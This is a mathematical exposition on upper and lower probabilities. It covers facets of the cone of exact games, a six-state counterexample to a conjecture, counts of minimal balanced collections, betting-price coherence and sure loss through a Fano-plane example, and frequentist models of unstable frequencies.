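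Exact games may take negative values, so an upper probability also has to satisfy the N inequalities v(Ω∖{s}) ≤ 1, meaning that the lower probability of a single state is not negative. No other inequality is needed, because a measure in the core gives every state at least its lower probability. The shortest lists for upper probabilities therefore have 3, 9, 48 and 285 entries. The new inequalities make none of the old ones redundant, because adding a large positive amount for every player and rescaling the total to 1 turns any game on a facet into a game on the same facet whose values are all positive.

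On four states the six types come in three pairs.

| All listed events lie inside A | All listed events contain A | Number of each |
|---|---|---|
| v(ab) ≤ v(a) + v(b) | 1 + v(cd) ≤ v(acd) + v(bcd) | 6 |
| v(abc) ≤ v(a) + v(bc) | 1 + v(d) ≤ v(ad) + v(bcd) | 12 |
| 2v(abc) ≤ v(ab) + v(ac) + v(bc) | 1 + 2v(d) ≤ v(ad) + v(bd) + v(cd) | 4 |

Taking the complement of every event turns each inequality in the left column into one of the type beside it.

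### A conjecture that fails on six states

Kroupa and Studený conjectured that this pattern continues for any number of players. The inequalities for covers of A by events inside A would be on the left, and their mirror images under complements would be on the right. They would keep only the *irreducible* covers, whose inequalities do not follow from a chain through an intermediate event. For example, v(abc) ≤ v(a) + v(b) + v(c) is reducible because it follows from v(abc) ≤ v(ab) + v(c) and v(ab) ≤ v(a) + v(b).

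The conjecture implies that a function is an upper probability if it satisfies the covering inequalities in which all listed events lie inside A and those in which all of them contain A. This consequence is easier to test, and it holds for functions of length. For those functions, covers inside an event gave the origin condition, covers by events that all contain it gave the endpoint condition, and the two conditions together were sufficient. The computed lists confirm the conjecture for up to five states.

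The claim that the two families are sufficient is false in general. Studený and Václav Kratochvíl refuted it in *Facets of the cone of exact games* (2022), where they also determined all the facets. According to the computed lists, a counterexample needs at least six states. The following function is a counterexample with six states.

Let the states be a, b, c and their partners a′, b′, c′. The events {a′, b, c}, {a, b′, c} and {a, b, c′} cover every state once and the states a, b and c twice, so every upper probability satisfies

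1 + v(abc) ≤ v(a′bc) + v(ab′c) + v(abc′).

None of the three events lies inside {a, b, c} or contains it. Now let v(C) = (3|C| + g(C))/18, where |C| is the number of states in C and the bonus g(C) is

- 0 if C is ∅, Ω or one of the three events just listed,
- 2 if C consists of one or two of the states a, b and c, or of all three together with one or two partners,
- 4 if C consists of one or two complete couples, such as {a, a′},
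- 3 in all other cases.

This v is increasing, with v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1. It gives {a, b, c} the value 12/18 and each of the three mixed events 9/18. The left side of the inequality is therefore 30/18 and the right side is 27/18, so v is not an upper probability.

Yet v satisfies both families. For covers inside an event C, it is enough to find an additive function φ on the subsets of C that is at most v everywhere and equal to v on C. Adding up φ over the listed events then gives the inequality. We define φ by giving each state in C 3/18 and distributing the bonus g(C), also in eighteenths, in a way that depends on how many of the three mixed events C contains.

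- If it contains none, or is itself one of them, split the bonus equally among its states.
- If it contains exactly one and is larger, split the bonus equally among the states outside that mixed event.
- If it contains two, the bonus is 2. Give −2 to the one state that the two mixed events share and 1 to each of the other four states.
- If it contains all three, then C = Ω and the bonus is 0.

Let C = {a, b, c, a′, b′}, which contains {a′, b, c} and {a, b′, c}. The state c receives −2 and each other state receives 1. Each mixed event then has a total bonus of 0, as v requires. The four states other than c total 4, the bonus of two complete couples. The remaining subsets of C and the other cases can be checked in the same way.

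The second family follows by symmetry. Replacing each event by its complement and then exchanging every state with its partner leaves all the bonuses unchanged, and it turns a cover by events that contain A into a cover of another event by events contained in it. The term 3|C|/18 does not affect the argument because it is additive and satisfies every exact covering inequality with equality.

The uniform measure lies below v and gives {a, b, c} probability 1/2. The failed inequality implies that no measure below v can give this event more than 27/18 − 1 = 1/2, so v exceeds the event's upper probability by 1/6.

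The correct description of the facets keeps the general form of the covering condition. Moving the n extra layers over A to the other side turns an exact cover into a set of weights on events. For every state, the weights of the events containing it add up to the same number k, and all weights are positive except the weight −n on A. Csóka and colleagues had characterised exact games by a condition of this kind, the usual balancedness condition with one weight allowed to be negative. Studený and Kratochvíl call the collections of events that carry such weights *semi-balanced*. They prove that the facets correspond one to one to the semi-balanced collections that are indecomposable, a condition that refines minimality.

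### Counting the conditions for a non-empty core

A weaker question is whether any measure lies below v. By linear programming duality, only covers with n = 0 matter here. Game theorists describe these covers with fractional weights. A collection of events is *balanced* if some positive weights on its members add up to exactly 1 on every state, and *minimal balanced* if no smaller part of it is balanced. Every partition of Ω is minimal balanced, with all weights equal to 1. For Ω = {a, b, c, d}, the collection {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c, d} is minimal balanced with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, but it is not a partition.

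Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 proved that a game m has a non-empty core if and only if, for every minimal balanced collection, the weighted sum of the values m(S) is at most m(N). For upper values the inequality is reversed, so the weighted sum of the values v(S) must be at least 1. The condition also requires v(Ω∖{s}) ≤ 1 for every state s, which ensures that no allocation in the core is negative.

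*On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four companies that could earn 100 by working together. Alone, they could earn 32, 25, 27 and 16, and the third and fourth together could earn 54. The four single amounts already total 100, so each company has to receive exactly what it could earn alone. The third and fourth would then receive 43 between them, and they could earn more by leaving together. The minimal balanced collection {1}, {2}, {3, 4} shows the problem directly, since 32 + 25 + 54 = 111 is more than 100.

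None of these conditions is redundant. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) prove in *On the set of balanced games* that every minimal balanced collection except the trivial one, Ω alone, gives its own facet of the cone of balanced games. There are therefore as many conditions as nontrivial minimal balanced collections. Bludov and Zuev (2025) count the minimal balanced collections for up to six states in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*. The table lists their counts, without the trivial collection, beside the number of facets for exact games.

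| States | Conditions for a non-empty core | Facets for exact games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 41 | 44 |
| 5 | 1,291 | 280 |
| 6 | 200,213 | |

Being an upper probability is a stronger property than having a non-empty core, but on five states it takes far fewer inequalities to characterize, 280 rather than 1,291. Every upper probability has a non-empty core, so the 280 inequalities imply all 1,291, with inequalities on smaller events as intermediate steps. For example, 1 ≤ v(a) + v(b) + v(c) + v(d) + v(e) follows from repeated use of subadditivity. A function with a non-empty core need not be subadditive, so the list of 1,291 must include this condition explicitly.

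Bludov and Zuev recount that Bezalel Peleg found a procedure in 1965 for building the minimal balanced collections on n + 1 states from those on n. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter later implemented it and generated all the collections for up to seven states. Beyond that, only estimates are available. For large n, the number of minimal balanced collections is approximately

2^(n² − n + 1) / n!,

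in the sense that the ratio of the two numbers tends to 1. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch, Laplace Mermoud and Miranda obtained this formula in January 2026. Bludov and Zuev, whose first version of November 2025 had upper and lower bounds that differed by a factor of order 2^n, then closed the gap with an independent proof.

The formula comes from counting matrices. A minimal balanced collection with n events, written in some order, is an n × n matrix M of zeros and ones in which each column marks the states in one event. M must be invertible, and the solution λ of Mλ = (1, …, 1), which gives the weights, must have only positive entries. There are 2^(n²) matrices of zeros and ones. A theorem of Konstantin Tikhomirov implies that for large n almost all of them are invertible and have no weight equal to 0, so it remains to count those whose weights are all positive. Bludov and Zuev sort the matrices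 into groups of 2^n, where matrices in the same group differ only in which events are replaced by their complements. They show that exactly two matrices in each group have only positive weights. These make up about 2/2^n of all matrices, and dividing their number by the n! orders of the events gives the formula. Collections with fewer than n events make up a vanishing share of the total.

The approximation is poor for small spaces. On six states it gives about 2.98 million, roughly fifteen times the true number. For particular sizes, Bludov and Zuev's lower bound

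2^(n² − n − 1) / (n!·(2^n − n))

is more useful. On eight states it guarantees at least 3.6 billion minimal balanced collections.

### Lists of inequalities or linear programmes

Checking a particular table of numbers doesn't require any of these lists. Solving the linear programme from the previous section for one event shows whether any measure lies below v, and solving it for every event other than ∅ and Ω shows whether v is an upper probability. With ten states, this takes 1,022 programmes, each with ten unknowns and about a thousand constraints, which a computer can solve easily.

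The table for v has 2^N entries, and the total size of all the programmes is a fixed power of that number. The number of minimal balanced collections grows roughly like 2^(N²), which is faster than any fixed power of 2^N, so a list of them becomes unmanageable much sooner than the table it is meant to check.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues faced the same choice when they looked for the balanced game closest to a given unbalanced one. The direct formulation has one constraint for each minimal balanced collection, and nobody has listed these collections for more than seven players. By adding n unknowns, they reduced the constraints to a number exponential in n and could solve the problem for up to 12 players. A further reformulation has only n unknowns and one constraint, and it took a few seconds to solve for 20 players.

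On a small space, someone only has to compute the list once. Studený recommends the facets of the exact cone as a direct test of whether a lower probability is coherent. With four states, the test means inserting the sixteen numbers into 48 inequalities, with no optimisation. A list also applies to every function at once, so it can be used in a general proof, unlike the output of a programme for one table. Halpern and Pucella wanted their theorem for this purpose, since a formula in their logic can contain only finitely many inequalities.

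The explicit bound also limits how long a proof that v fails the covering condition has to be. If v is increasing and fails, one extreme cover is enough to show it. That cover consists of at most N different events with whole-number weights of at most N^(N/2)/2^(N−1), so on ten states a reader has to check at most ten events, each with a weight of at most 195. Showing that v satisfies the condition takes more evidence, because each event requires a measure that never exceeds v and equals v on that event. One measure can serve several events, however, and in the four-state envelope four measures were enough for all sixteen.

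## Upper probabilities as betting prices

If an agent sells tickets at the prices v, anyone who finds a cover that v violates can use it to save money. A ticket on A pays 1 if A occurs and nothing otherwise. The proof of the covering theorem used such tickets to illustrate the functional p. In the theory that Cedric Smith began in 1961 and Peter Williams and Peter Walley developed, they define upper probability: v(A) is the lowest price at which the agent will sell a ticket on A. Strictly, it is an infimum, because the agent sells at every price above v(A) but perhaps not at v(A) itself. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019) call this the customary interpretation in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, and they read the lower probability of A as the highest price at which the agent will buy the ticket.

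Bruno de Finetti had used one price P(A), at which the agent must both buy and sell. Such prices have to be additive. If P(A ∪ B) were lower than P(A) + P(B) for disjoint A and B, a customer could buy the ticket on A ∪ B and sell the agent the two separate tickets. The payoffs would cancel and the customer would keep the difference. If P(A ∪ B) were higher, the customer would make the opposite trades. Smith and his successors let the agent quote two prices and refuse to trade between them. An agent who uses the credal set for the bag of marbles sells tickets on blue at 0.7 and buys them only at 0, but both buys and sells tickets on red at 0.3.

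The two prices obey the same duality as upper and lower probabilities. After selling a ticket on A for v(A), the agent has

v(A) − I(A) = I(Aᶜ) − (1 − v(A)),

which is also the result of buying a ticket on Aᶜ for 1 − v(A). A list of selling prices for all events therefore contains the buying prices as well.

Buying and selling prices can differ even when the bookmaker knows the fair price. Corsato and colleagues describe a bookmaker who multiplies the fair price P₀(A) of every ticket by 1 + δ and caps the result at 1. With δ = 0.1, a ticket with a fair price of 0.5 sells for 0.55. But a ticket with a fair price of 0.01 sells for 0.011, and if each sale costs the bookmaker 0.02 to handle, the sale loses money whether or not A occurs. Adding a fixed amount to every price solves the problem. Walley (1996) points out that belief functions and possibility measures can also serve as buying or selling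 prices.

### Covers as purchases

Suppose that a customer buys one ticket on each event in an (n,k)-cover A₁, …, Aₘ of A. At least k of the tickets pay in every state, and at least n + k of them pay if A occurs. The customer can set aside k, which is certain, and what remains is worth at least n tickets on A. These n tickets have cost

v(A₁) + … + v(Aₘ) − k.

The covering condition requires any combination of tickets that always pays at least as much as n tickets on A to cost at least n·v(A), so nobody can get tickets on A for less than the quoted price by combining other tickets.

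The simple inequalities are the cases in which a customer buys two tickets. If A and B are disjoint, tickets on A and B together pay the same as a ticket on A ∪ B. If C ∪ D = Ω, tickets on C and D together pay 2 on C ∩ D and 1 elsewhere, so a customer who buys both effectively pays v(C) + v(D) − 1 for a ticket on C ∩ D.

### A quoted price that is too high

The function w on the states a, b, c and d agrees with the envelope of four measures except that w(abc) = 3/4 + ε, where 0 < ε < 1/8. Tickets on ab, ac and bc cost 1/2 each. Together they pay 2 if a, b or c occurs and nothing if d occurs, so a customer who buys all three gets the equivalent of two tickets on abc for 3/2. That is 3/4 per ticket, so nobody has a reason to pay 3/4 + ε.

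This mistake does not expose the agent to a sure loss. The uniform measure gives each ticket an expected payoff no higher than its price, so no purchase puts the customer ahead in every state. The prices are still inconsistent. Suppose that someone offers the agent 3/4 + ε/2 each for two tickets on {a, b, c}. The agent refuses, because the offer is below the quoted price, but will sell one ticket on each of the three pairs in {a, b, c} for a total of 3/2. Both deals require the agent to pay out the same amount in every state, and the refused one brings in ε more.

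Prices are *coherent* if no combination of sales leaves the agent worse off in every state than selling some number of tickets on one event at the quoted price. This is Walley's condition for gambles, applied to tickets. The prices w violate it, because selling the three pairs is worse by 2ε in every state than selling two tickets on {a, b, c} at 3/4 + ε. On an algebra of events, coherence is equivalent to the covering condition, so the coherent price lists are exactly the upper probabilities. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler credits Smith with showing that coherent prices are envelopes and Walley with strengthening this to a characterisation.

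*Natural extension* replaces each quoted price v(A) with p(I(A)), the lowest price at which the agent is already committed to selling a ticket on A. In w, this changes only the price of {a, b, c}, which falls to 3/4. The quoted price of {a, b, c} implied that the agent would pay at most 1/4 − ε for a ticket on d. But the agent was already willing to pay 1/4, because selling two tickets on {a, b, c} for 3/2 amounts to buying two tickets on d for 1/4 each.

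Buying the tickets in a cover is a game with a single round, and the same idea works for bets placed one after another. *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) studies a game devised by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk. In each round Forecaster offers gambles, Skeptic chooses among them, and Reality decides the outcome. The upper expectation of a payoff that depends on the whole course of the game is the smallest starting capital with which Skeptic can guarantee ending with at least that payoff.

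### Seven tickets that always pay more than they cost

Some price lists guarantee the seller a loss. The smallest example is the pair of experts whose combined prices were 0.5 and 0.3 for the only two states. A customer who buys both tickets pays 0.8 and always receives 1. These prices violate subadditivity, but other lists satisfy both simple inequalities and still guarantee the customer a profit.

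Take seven states, numbered 1 to 7, and call these seven triples *lines*:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

Let the states be the seven points of the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane. Each line contains three states, and each state lies on three lines. Every two states lie on exactly one line, and every two lines meet in exactly one state. Let the selling price v(A) of a bet on A depend only on the number of states in A, except that lines are cheaper than other triples. The buying price is 1 − v(Aᶜ).

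| Event | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| one state | 0.2 | 0 |
| two states | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a line | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| three states not forming a line | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| the four states outside a line | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| any other four states | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| five states | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| six states | 1 | 0.8 |
| all seven states | 1 | 1 |

The simple inequalities are easier to check if we write the covering-pair inequality in terms of buying prices. With A = Cᶜ and B = Dᶜ, it becomes L(A) + L(B) ≤ L(A ∪ B) for disjoint A and B. The next table compares the prices of disjoint non-empty events A and B with the price of their union, in the least favourable case for each size.

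| States in A ∪ B | Lowest v(A) + v(B) | Highest v(A ∪ B) | Highest L(A) + L(B) | Lowest L(A ∪ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row the second column is at least the third, and the fourth is at most the fifth. The geometry matters only for the selling prices in the row for six states. Tickets on two disjoint lines would together cost 0.8 and replace a ticket that costs 1, but no two lines are disjoint.

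So v satisfies both simple inequalities. But a customer who buys a ticket on each of the seven lines pays 2.8 and gains 0.2 in every state, because every state lies on three lines and so exactly three tickets pay out. The customer still gains even though v(A) is only an infimum, because seven tickets at 0.41 each would cost 2.87, which is less than 3.

No purchase of six or fewer tickets guarantees a profit. Under the uniform measure, a ticket on a line has an expected payoff of 15/35 and costs 14/35, while every other ticket costs at least its expected payoff. A purchase that includes q tickets on lines therefore has an expected profit of at most q/35, and its guaranteed profit is no larger. All prices are multiples of 0.2 and the guaranteed payoff is a whole number, so a guaranteed profit is at least 0.2, or 7/35, which requires at least seven tickets on lines.

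The simple inequalities do not guarantee a probability between L and v, though Suppes and Zanotti explain why one might expect them to. L is superadditive on disjoint events and v is subadditive, and a version of the Hahn-Banach theorem, due to P. Kranz, places an additive function between a superadditive and a subadditive one. But the theorem needs both properties for all sums of indicators, not just for disjoint events. Suppes and Zanotti credit Walley with a counterexample on seven atoms, in 1981, and Papamarcou and Fine (1986), in *A Note on Undominated Lower Probabilities*, with generalising it.

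### Sure loss

A price list incurs *sure loss* if a customer can buy finitely many tickets that pay more than they cost in every state. Equivalently, some list of events covers Ω k times, and the tickets on those events cost less than k in total. Coherence rules this out, because avoiding sure loss is the covering condition with n = 0. The converse is false, since w avoids sure loss but is not coherent.

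When v(Ω) = 1, a price list avoids sure loss exactly when its core is not empty. Linear programming duality proves this on finite spaces, and the Hahn-Banach construction extends it to infinite algebras. If no cover of Ω costs too little, then p(0) = 0, and the construction produces a measure below v, which need not equal v on any particular event. In the table of prices for the seven-state list, each line has the same buying and selling price, so a measure in the core would give each line exactly 0.4. The seven probabilities would then total 2.8, but they must total 3, so the core is empty.

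Suppes and Zanotti prove a version for agents who quote buying prices L and selling prices U that need not be linked by duality. Some probability measure lies between L and U exactly when the following holds for any two lists of events A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bᵣ whose tickets have the same total payoff in every state:

L(A₁) + … + L(Aₘ) ≤ U(B₁) + … + U(Bᵣ).

If the inequality fails, a customer buys the second list from the agent, sells the first list to the agent and keeps the difference. In the seven-state case, the second list is the lines and the first is three copies of Ω, for which the agent would pay 3.

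Some weaker requirements do not rule out sure loss. In *Probability Inequalities with Imprecise Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig use *2-coherence*, a condition on at most two transactions at a time. On all subsets of a finite space, it requires only that v be monotone, with v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1, and that no event's buying price exceed its selling price. The seven-state list meets these conditions. Pelessoni and Vicig value 2-coherence because it is enough to prove results such as Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is large, but they note that it permits an empty credal set.

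Natural extension can repair an incoherent list only if the list avoids sure loss. Here the customer can buy the seven lines any number of times and put the profit of 0.2 from each purchase towards any other ticket, so p(I(A)) is −∞ for every A. The agent has to raise some prices. The smallest equal increase that works raises the price of each line from 14/35 to 15/35. The seven lines then cost exactly 3, and the uniform measure lies in the core. The list now avoids sure loss but is still not coherent. The three lines through state 1 cover that state three times and every other state once, so for 9/7 the customer gets a certain payoff of 1 and two tickets on state 1. Each of these tickets therefore costs 1/7 rather than 0.2. The same holds for the other states, and natural extension lowers every price to that of the uniform measure, which leaves the agent with no imprecision.

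These arguments assume that the agent will make any combination of sales that are acceptable one at a time. Suppose the customer has bought tickets on six lines for 2.4. The agent owes 2 if the state lies on the remaining line and 3 otherwise, and so stands to gain 0.4 or lose 0.6. Selling the last ticket for 0.4 makes a loss of 0.2 certain. A careful agent would refuse, or ask for at least 0.6. But the listed prices are supposed to hold whatever else the agent has sold, so an agent who adjusts them has not really adopted the list. Real bookmakers adjust their prices all the time, but Corsato and colleagues regard the betting scheme mainly as an abstract device for eliciting and grading uncertainty. On that reading, the sure loss shows that the seven-state numbers are inconsistent as evaluations of a single state of uncertainty, whether or not anyone trades.

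### Unstable frequencies

Terrence Fine, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, wanted upper and lower probabilities to describe physical processes instead of an agent's prices. As part of this programme, he and Walley published a frequentist theory of upper and lower probability in 1982. In *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages*, Kumar and Fine (1985) define a lower probability by the simple inequalities: non-negativity, L(Ω) = 1, duality, superadditivity of L and subadditivity of the upper function on disjoint events. They call L *dominated* if some probability measure is at least L on every event. The function w corresponds to a dominated lower probability that is not a lower envelope, and the seven-state list corresponds to an *undominated* one.

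Flicker noise, a slow fluctuation in electronic devices, motivated Kumar and Fine. Physicists have no reason to think that its mechanism changes over time, so a model should be *stationary*, meaning that the same event has the same probability whether one starts watching now or later. Physical considerations also suggest that the long-run averages stay bounded, yet the data suggest that they never converge. No probability measure can have all three features, because under a stationary measure bounded averages converge with probability 1. Kumar and Fine also found it philosophically odd that assuming stationarity should commit one to stable averages.

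Consider infinite sequences of trials with finitely many possible outcomes, and let D be the event that some outcome's relative frequency fails to converge. Lower probabilities are less restrictive than probability measures, but Kumar and Fine prove that a dominated lower probability L still gives L(D) = 0 if it is stationary and continuous. Continuity here means that if *finitary* events C₁, C₂, … (events that concern only finitely many trials) increase to their union C, then L(Cᵢ) tends to L(C).

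The proof starts from any measure μ above L. Shifting μ by one trial, two trials and so on gives further measures that lie above L on the finitary events, because L doesn't change under shifts. Averages of these measures also lie above L. There are only countably many finitary events, so some sequence of longer and longer averages converges on every one of them, and its limit ν is a stationary measure above L. Since ν is stationary, ν(D) = 0. For any δ > 0, D therefore lies inside the union of a growing sequence of finitary events Cᵢ with ν(Cᵢ) ≤ δ. Each L(Cᵢ) is at most δ because ν lies above L, so L of the union is at most δ by continuity, and L(D) is at most δ by monotonicity.

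Dominated models can make divergence certain if they give up continuity. One example is the lower envelope of all measures under which a coin's chance of heads varies from toss to toss between two bounds and the average chance keeps swinging from one bound to the other. This envelope is stationary and gives D the value 1. The envelope of the measures whose average chance instead converges to the midpoint gives convergence the value 1. The two envelopes agree on every finitary event, because the chances on finitely many tosses do not restrict the limiting average, so finite data could not favour one model over the other. Kumar and Fine concluded that better models would have to come from outside the dominated class.

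In *Continuous Lower Probability-Based Models for Stationary Processes*, Grize and Fine (1987) constructed a stationary lower probability that is continuous on the finitary events and gives a positive value to the event that time averages diverge. They also proved that no stationary lower probability that is continuous on all events can give this event a positive value.

Undominated functions are not rare either. Papamarcou and Fine showed in 1986 that the set of them, viewed as vectors of numbers, has the same dimension as the set of all lower probabilities. For example, suppose each event's price in the seven-state list is replaced by 9/10 of that price plus 1/10 of n(14 − n)/49, where n is the number of states in the event. All the nontrivial simple inequalities become strict, and the seven lines together cost about 2.991. Small changes to any of the prices therefore preserve both the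 simple inequalities and the sure loss.

They also showed that any lower probability on a finite algebra, even an ordinary probability measure, extends to an undominated one on a larger finite algebra. For a fair coin, the larger algebra can be built on the fourteen pairs of a coin side and one of the seven states. The price of a ticket on B is the average of the seven-state prices of its heads part and its tails part. Bets on the coin alone then keep their fair prices and the simple inequalities still hold, but tickets on all seven lines still cost 2.8 in total and pay 3.

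The objection to such models is that an agent who uses their values as prices is certain to lose money after finitely many trials. Kumar and Fine's proof uses domination only on the finitary events. Since Grize and Fine's model is continuous and gives divergence a positive value, no measure can lie above it even on those events. An empty core is equivalent to sure loss, so there are finitely many tickets on finitary events that together cost less than they are certain to pay, and finitely many trials settle them all.

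Fine's programme can answer that a description of noise is not an offer to sell bets. But the upper probabilities in an undominated model cannot be records of relative frequencies either. In any finite run of trials, relative frequencies form a probability measure. When the set of outcomes is finite, the limit superior of each event's frequency is therefore an upper envelope, taken over the limit points of these measures. In the example with seven outcomes, each outcome lies on three of the seven lines, so the frequencies of the lines always total 3. Some line must then have a frequency of at least 3/7 infinitely often, so no sequence satisfies a bound of 0.4 on every line. An undominated model of a process therefore needs an interpretation other than prices or frequencies.

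Fine and his colleagues later returned to envelopes. In *Unstable Collectives and Envelopes of Probability Measures*, Papamarcou and Fine showed that envelopes of measures can model sequences that have unstable frequencies but still count as independent in Richard von Mises's sense, which requires certain long-run properties to persist when one selects trials by a rule that depends only on the past. In *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures* (2001), Pablo Fierens and Fine wrote that the "somewhat pathological nature" of undominated lower probability had led them to the more tractable envelopes.

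They also gave up limits, arguing that only finite sequences occur in practice. In their account, no single measure in the set is the true one, and the relative frequencies of a typical sequence repeatedly come close to each measure in the set and to no others. A coin that has landed heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses needs at least 500 more tosses to reach a frequency of 0.6, even if they all land heads. Each swing between 0.4 and 0.6 increases the total number of tosses by at least half, so the swings take longer and longer. Fierens and Fine simulated sequences of this kind for three outcomes with probabilities close to 1/3, where moving between two extreme measures of the set takes only about 14 per cent more trials. They then applied their method to the vowels in text from an Internet message source, as a possible example of a real process that no single measure describes.

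## Two sets of measures with the same upper probability

Every coherent upper probability is the upper envelope of some credal set, and usually of many, all of them contained in the core. In the four-state example, at least one of the measures μ₁ to μ₄ attains the upper probability of each event, so any subset of the core that contains all four has the same upper probability.

### A segment inside its core

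Let p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) be probability measures on the states a, b and c, and let the credal set be the segment between them, which consists of all their weighted averages. The probability of an event changes linearly along the segment, so it reaches its maximum at p or q.

| Event | p | q | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {b} | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
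| {c} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| {a, b} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| {a, c} | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| {b, c} | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

By duality, these bounds require P(a) to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and P(b) between 0.3 and 0.4. The bounds on c then hold automatically. The core is therefore a parallelogram with corners p, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), q and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the segment is one of its diagonals.

The two sets have the same upper probability on every event, but they give different ranges for the expectation of the gamble X that pays 1 on a, −2 on b and nothing on c. This expectation is P(a) − 2P(b), which is −0.4 at both p and q and therefore all along the segment. Over the core it ranges from 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The ranges differ because every measure on the segment satisfies P(b) = 0.2 + P(a)/2, while the bounds on events limit P(a) and P(b) separately.

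Suppose an agent is offered X together with a payment of 0.45. Every measure on the segment gives this offer an expected gain of 0.05. On the core, the expected gain runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so a cautious agent who remembers only the upper probabilities will refuse. If the agent learns that c did not occur, the two sets also give different ranges for the conditional probability of a, from 0.4 to 0.5 on the segment and from 1/3 to 4/7 on the core.

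This example has a smallest set as well as a largest one. Among the measures that respect every bound, only p gives {c} the value 0.5 and only q gives {a, b} the value 0.8. Every credal set that has this upper probability and is *closed*, meaning that it contains its limits, therefore contains both p and q, and the segment between them is the smallest such set that is also convex. Some other upper probabilities have no smallest set. For example, the measures (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) give each state an upper probability of 0.5 and each pair 0.8. So do (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the two lists have no measure in common.

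### Comparisons that event bounds cannot express

Sets like the segment arise whenever someone knows how probabilities compare but not what they are. Halpern varies the bag of marbles to show this. One bag holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles. We know only that another bag holds as many blue marbles as yellow. In both cases blue and yellow each have upper probability 0.5, and every other colour or pair of colours has upper probability 1. But if the marble turns out not to be red, the probability of blue is exactly 1/2 for the second bag and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first.

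*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an example about a football match. A subject judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements define a triangle of measures. At one corner all three results are equally likely. At the other two a win has probability 1/2, and the other half either goes entirely to a draw or is split equally between a draw and a loss. The upper probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, and the lower ones are 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The core of these numbers has five corners, and one of the two new ones, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), makes a draw more probable than a win, which contradicts the subject's second judgement.

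No bounds on the probabilities of events could have preserved the judgement. Requiring the lower probability of a win to be at least the upper probability of a draw would be too strong, since the subject's own triangle fails it. In terms of gambles, the judgement is that the gamble paying 1 for a win and −1 for a draw has a lower expectation of at least 0. This lower expectation is 0 on the triangle and −1/6 on the core.

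Upper probabilities of events can determine a set of measures before conditioning but not after. In another of Walley's examples, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The possible measures form a segment, from the one under which the tosses always agree to the one under which they always differ. The only constraints are that each toss lands heads with probability 1/2. These are constraints on events, so the upper probabilities determine the whole segment. Conditioning on at least one toss landing heads gives a new segment, from certainty of two heads to an even chance between heads-tails and tails-heads. This is Halpern's second bag, with two heads in the place of red, and its upper probabilities are the same as those of his first bag.

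### Recovering the set from expectations

Three axioms from the section on the covering theorem characterise the upper expectation E(f) of a gamble f. E(f) is at most sup f, and E is subadditive and positively homogeneous. T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) adopt these axioms in *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* because they make sense both for selling prices and for envelopes of expectations. Halpern calls this characterisation simpler than the one for events, which needs long lists of inequalities because the sum of two indicators is seldom an indicator. On five states, the shortest complete list for events has 285 inequalities, while the three axioms are the same on every space.

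Applied to the table above, the axioms show how far event values determine E(X). Since X = I(a) − 2I(b), subadditivity gives

E(X) ≤ E(I(a)) + 2E(−I(b)) = 0.4 − 2·0.3 = −0.2,

where 0.3 is the lower probability of b. Also I(a) = X + 2I(b), so 0.4 ≤ E(X) + 2·0.4 and E(X) ≥ −0.4. The event values allow anything between −0.4 and −0.2. The segment attains the lower limit and the core the upper one.

On a finite space, two different closed convex credal sets cannot have the same upper expectation for every gamble. Let M be such a set, and let E be its upper expectation. Then M consists of exactly those measures whose expectation of every gamble f is at most E(f). Every measure in M satisfies this bound by the definition of E. For a measure μ outside M, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a gamble f whose expectation under μ exceeds E(f), because linear functions of the measure are expectations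 of gambles. For example, if M is the segment and μ is the corner (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) of the parallelogram, we can take f = X, whose expectation is −0.2 under μ and −0.4 under every measure on the segment.

Bounds on events can separate measures only by indicators. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (Škulj, 2022) studies the shapes that result. If we draw the measures on three states as points of a triangle, each event bound cuts the triangle along a line parallel to one of its sides. The core of any upper probability is therefore a polygon with at most six sides, each parallel to a side of the triangle. The segment from p to q is not parallel to any side of the triangle, so it is not the core of its envelope. Neither is a small disc around the centre, because the core of its envelope is a hexagon. The survey *Uncertainty measures* (2021) notes more generally that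 bounds on events cannot describe every credal set.

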